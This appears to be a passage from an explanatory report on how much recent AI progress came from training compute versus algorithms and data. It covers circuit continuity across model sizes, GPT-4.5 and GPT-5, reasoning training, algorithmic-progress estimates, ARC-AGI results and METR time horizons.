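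Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models can learn. This makes comparison possible, but it also makes new mechanisms less likely to appear in larger models, because the small models' methods already work on those tasks. They think trends may well differ on more complex tasks. Their results are good evidence that increasing a model's size does not replace existing mechanisms on simple tasks, but weak evidence about abilities that only large models have.

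Work from 2026 broadly supports partial continuity. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used circuits from smaller models to predict those in larger ones, across two model families and six tasks. The predictions often worked, but less well for harder pairs of models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the share of a model's connections in its circuits fell from about 30% in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to about 3% in one with 1.4 billion. The larger model's circuits could still contain more connections, because it has many more connections in total.

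The best candidate for an internal reorganisation as models grow comes from *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), which compares three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models with between 160 million and 7 billion parameters. To test how Qwen2.5 models recall facts, such as the capital of France, Venkatesh switched off all the attention heads in the first layer. Accuracy fell by 36% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 97% in the 1.5-billion one and 93% in the 7-billion one. Venkatesh calls this change with size a phase transition.

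With only three model sizes, it's hard to tell a sharp transition from a gradual one. Damage to the first layer may also disrupt everything that follows, so the large drops don't show that the facts are stored there or that the larger models retrieve them by a new method. The number of heads whose removal breaks the smallest model's factual recall is also inconsistent, with eight in the text and one in a table.

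Venkatesh found more broadly that the design of the attention layers predicts the shape of a circuit better than model size does. In a test of induction, he had to switch off 22 attention heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to do 80% of the possible damage, and 28 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. In the Qwen2.5 models, whose heads share some of their components, two to six were enough. The two families also differ in training data and procedure, so he could not isolate the effect of design.

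Comparisons like these depend on which examples researchers use. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that the same model can use different mechanisms for variants of a single task. In some cases, including variants of the task with the two names, the circuit found for each variant could not explain the model's behaviour on the other. A difference between a small and a large model might therefore come from the choice of sentences, and a match on one set of sentences might not hold for another.

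There is little evidence to compare for much larger models. Venkatesh cites earlier work on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which the standard methods still located relevant parts of the model, but the researchers only partly understood what those parts did. To show that size had produced a new mechanism, researchers would have to explain how a large model performs a task that smaller ones fail, and check that the smaller ones do not develop the same circuit with more training.

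## How much recent progress came from compute alone

Researchers can estimate how much of the largest models' improvement came from extra compute, even though they cannot yet explain how those models work internally. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a natural starting point. Since then, developers have used brute-force scaling by running larger training jobs. They have also changed how models train, what data they learn from and how long they work on an answer, and these changes combine more compute with new ideas.

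### GPT-4.5 as a test of larger training runs

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the closest thing since GPT-4 to a public test of scaling up compute alone. The company mainly scaled up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to the newsletter article *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason before answering.

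| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every test and scored far higher on factual knowledge than both GPT-4o and o3-mini. o3-mini was much better at mathematics and fixing software bugs, but GPT-4.5 was well ahead of it on SWE-Lancer, another programming test. OpenAI claimed that each tenfold increase in compute brings "novel capabilities". These scores are weak evidence for that, because GPT-4o could already do part of each test.

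People disagreed about whether GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that pre-training had begun to offer diminishing returns. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the model proof that scaling could continue and said it performed as expected for its size, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* supports Chen with a comparison based on eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of each other in 2024, so their methods probably changed little. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as the Llama trend predicts for a tenfold increase in compute.

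The comparison is rough because Meta's models may not improve with compute at the same rate as OpenAI's, and OpenAI says it also improved GPT-4.5's design and training procedure. A model can match the trend and still disappoint its developer if another method produces better results for the same money. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

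### Training models to reason

OpenAI's o1, which it previewed in September 2024, and its successor o3 belong to a group called reasoning models. OpenAI has not published its full procedure, but the general method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, including its working.
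2. A program checks the results.
3. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of steps that led to correct results.
4. The cycle repeats with other problems.

A model can learn to split a problem into parts or recheck a doubtful step without being given examples of good reasoning. Once trained, it can reason at length before it answers, and a developer can use still more inference compute by having it attempt the same question many times and choosing the most common answer.

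AlphaZero had already used reinforcement learning to master chess. Applying it to a language model's written reasoning was a new idea, or at least a new use of an old one, so the first developer to make it work achieved algorithmic progress. A developer who then runs the same training for ten times as long is only adding compute. Longer thinking is also extra compute, but it helps mainly because the training has taught the model to use the extra tokens. This is why Chollet said that more compute could not have made GPT-4 match o3. Reasoning training also depended on earlier scaling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2.

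Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training (all the training that follows). The new techniques let the developer get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget, which lowers the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between tests.

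Post-training used so little compute at first that developers could increase it quickly without adding much to the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Two such increases would take spending on it from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, matching the original pre-training budget. After that, each further increase would cost about as much as enlarging the whole training run.

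### How GPT-5 improved with a smaller training run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably used less training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. On that trend, according to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because this gave better returns. OpenAI was losing customers to competitors, it says, and would not have had time to prepare the experiments and training problems needed to do the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5.

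This estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that, according to media reports, most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. So GPT-5 shows that a model can improve with a smaller final run, but OpenAI probably used more compute overall to develop it. A larger model may also have produced some of GPT-5's training data, in which case part of the larger model's training compute arguably belongs in the total.

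Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no one appears to have published estimates of training compute for it or for the other closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of this year's progress came from larger training runs.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from 231 models that researchers had tested on standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and replaced model size, N, and training data, D, with "effective" amounts that grow with the publication year, Y:

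N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. A later model thus counts as if it were larger and had trained on more text. The values of a and b are those that best fit the measured losses. In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, falling to roughly a third of its previous level each year.

At this rate, efficiency would have improved 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the compute that developers used rose about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for nearly 60% of the combined increase. The team also calculated each factor's contribution to better predictions, averaged over the different orders in which the factors could have improved. By this method, more compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains. The study covers only pre-training through 2023, so it does not cover reasoning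 models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the analysis to more recent models. No single test covers the whole period, because old ones become too easy and new ones start out too hard. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, using a formula much like the Elo formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(M − H)))

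M is the model's ability, H is the test's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. They then related ability to training compute, F:

M = k ln F + q

Here k is the benefit of compute and q is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimates of k come from comparing models within each of three Llama generations, because models in the same generation shared a training method. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Across the three generations, this factor ranged from 1 to 50.

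The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how much compute contributed to the gains since GPT-4. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, which is about 80% of GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4. GPT-5 gained 1.05 over GPT-4 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so larger training runs explain at most about 37% of its gain. This limit would be 26% with the lowest value of k for the Llama models and 44% with the highest.

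The calculation assumes that OpenAI's models benefit from compute as much as Meta's do. It also understates the total contribution of compute, because GPT-5's score is for a setting that uses extra compute for long reasoning before each answer. Even so, it suggests that scale explains most of GPT-4.5's gain but less than half of GPT-5's.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated how much less training compute other developers need each year to match an existing level of ability. For each of many ability levels, its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line through them. The median line gives a 16-fold fall in compute each year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgment gives about 60-fold.

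| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined test scores of leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with a known level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200, forecast for the next year |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

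### Why the estimates disagree

Catching up is easier than being first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance but took only 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A developer can reach a level of ability this way only if a stronger model already exists, so MIRI's estimate is a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

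Most of the disagreement comes from scarce data. Companies rarely publish training compute, and a line through a few models can have almost any slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that trend continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate has a different weakness, which is that it assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce their estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

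Test scores can also rise faster than ability. Readers of MIRI's post objected that developers increasingly prepare models for well-known tests and that test questions leak into training data. But better data can bring real improvements. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 learned from vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which few people need.

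*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared progress in algorithms with progress in data in a small experiment. The experiment replaced GPT-2's model design and training recipe with those of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and replaced a 2019 collection of web pages with a carefully filtered one from 2025. The better data accounted for most of the improvement. Estimates that attribute all progress not due to compute to algorithms therefore include a good deal of work on data, and much of the newer data took compute to produce.

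OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it does substantially better on the MMLU exam. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year. The comparison is good evidence that progress does not require ever larger training runs, though larger models may have helped produce the newer model's training data.

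Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from better software. Ho and colleagues' central estimates for 2025 are similar, with algorithms and data adding about 0.30 of the 0.55 units that leading models gained each year. However, their range for that contribution is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or from less than a fifth of the total to more than nine-tenths.

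### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these percentages assume that compute and ideas contribute separately. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing individual improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the improvements together delivered only a 7.9-fold gain.

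That is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for roughly the same period. Comparing networks at several sizes explained most of the difference. Transformers improved faster than LSTMs as compute grew, so their advantage increased from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the later change in how developers divided compute between model size and data accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

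A simplified example shows how an old idea can keep producing new gains. Suppose two designs perform equally well at some starting level of compute. Beyond that level, the first design's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, and the second's to the power of −0.06. At a million times the starting compute, the second design can match the first with one-tenth as much compute. At a trillion times, it needs only one-hundredth as much. A researcher who compared the two designs as compute grew over the years would measure steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything since the second design.

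In this example, the second design offers no advantage without more compute, and more compute with the first design brings only the slower improvement. Some of the gain therefore requires both the second design and more compute. Any rule for dividing that part between them is a convention, so we can't say what share of the total gain came from the design.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. As these models get larger, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they remain about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

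The figure of 3,360 is uncertain because the largest transformers in the experiment had only 29 million parameters, and the team had to extrapolate its curves over about five orders of magnitude of compute. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. The broader conclusion is more secure, because transformers' advantage already grew within the range the team tested. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise distinguishes improvements that work at any scale from those that help little, or even hurt, until a model is large enough.

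This affects forecasts of what would happen if AI took over AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers usually treat capability as algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute, so a thousandfold gain in either would be worth the same. At the opposite extreme, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Real progress probably lies somewhere between. The more progress depends on scale, the more a shortage of chips or power would also slow progress in algorithms.

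### ARC-AGI as a worked case

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to resist systems that succeed mainly through scale and stored knowledge, which makes them a useful case. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since introduced two more versions. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules a player has to discover. Humans can solve all of the games.

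| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, early version | 75.7% and 87.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best language models | 3.0% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best language models | Above 90% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
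| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers greatly enlarged their training runs, but the ARC-AGI score rose by only five percentage points. The much larger gain with o3 came with reasoning training and much longer thinking. OpenAI had also included most of the public practice puzzles in o3's training data, as Chollet reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The lower of o3's two scores cost about $20 per puzzle by the ARC Prize Foundation's first estimate. The higher score took about 172 times as much compute, or roughly $3,400 per puzzle at the same rate.

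Both results came from the same model, so the difference between them shows the effect of inference compute alone. Using 172 times as much compute added 11.8 percentage points, or about five points for each tenfold increase. The 70-point gap between GPT-4o and the cheaper o3 result is much too large to explain at that rate, so the new training must have contributed a great deal. The foundation has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle, a fortieth of o3's lower price.

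Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to above 90% in fourteen months. By then reasoning training was standard, and developers were applying it to many more problems. They could also generate practice puzzles similar to the public examples. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over about a year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a likelier explanation than methods that help only at large scale. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each factor contributed to the gains on ARC-AGI-2.

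The first ARC-AGI-3 results compare different models from different companies, so they cannot isolate the effect of compute either. The two results for GPT-6 Astra are more informative because the model's parameters were identical in both. The ARC Prize Foundation reported both scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The two runs used different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passes it information and carries out its moves. The harness behind the higher score used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The extra 37 points therefore came from how the software used the model, possibly with a different amount of inference compute.

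The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models. The higher score also matters to anyone who wants to know what an AI system can do, because people use models together with such software. Neither result shows that a larger training run was enough. Chollet was right that larger text predictors would make little progress on his puzzles, but their low scores did not reflect a lasting limit on language models.

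### A straight line and an exponential curve

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with different units. GPT-4 scores about 126 points, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The best score has risen roughly steadily since 2024, by about 14 or 15 points a year.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or one doubling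 every five months. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is only about a third of a doubling.

The index suggests steady progress and the time horizon suggests explosive progress, but the two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that ability on their original scale, M, predicts the time horizon in minutes fairly well:

time horizon = e^(3.69M − 4.58)

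The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, close to METR's figures. Each equal addition to M multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, just as equal gains in Elo points multiply the odds of winning. The horizon therefore grows exponentially when M rises linearly. If M rises by 0.55 a year, the horizon becomes about 7.6 times as long each year, doubling roughly every four months.

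Under the same formula, with k at 0.168, ability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same 0.39 units of ability, which makes the time horizon about 4.2 times as long. Whether returns seem to diminish depends on the measure, because the same gain can look like a small step in test scores or like more than a quadrupling of task length.

This link combines two separate fits, and it may not hold for much longer tasks. METR's May 2026 chart puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The single scale also leaves out differences between models. Claude models, for example, do better at programming than their overall ability predicts but worse on a test that involves images.

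The pace of progress on both measures seems to have increased in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that ability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, but METR's data show a similar change. Every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so larger training runs probably did not cause the faster pace.
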